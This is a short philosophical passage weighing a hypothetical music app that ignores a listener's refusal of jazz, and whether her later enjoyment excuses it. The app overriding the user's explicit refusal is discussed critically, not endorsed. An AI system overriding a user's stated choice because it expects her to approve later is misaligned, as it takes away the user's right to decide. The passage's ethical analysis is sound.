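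The hard case is a listener who refuses jazz in January, hears it anyway because the app ignores her, and is glad in March. If her taste changed, her later approval shouldn't excuse the app, because otherwise an app that was good enough at changing minds could ignore any refusal and be excused. If she only learned what she liked, she has lost nothing by her own standards except the right to decide, and people disagree about how much that right matters in a music app.
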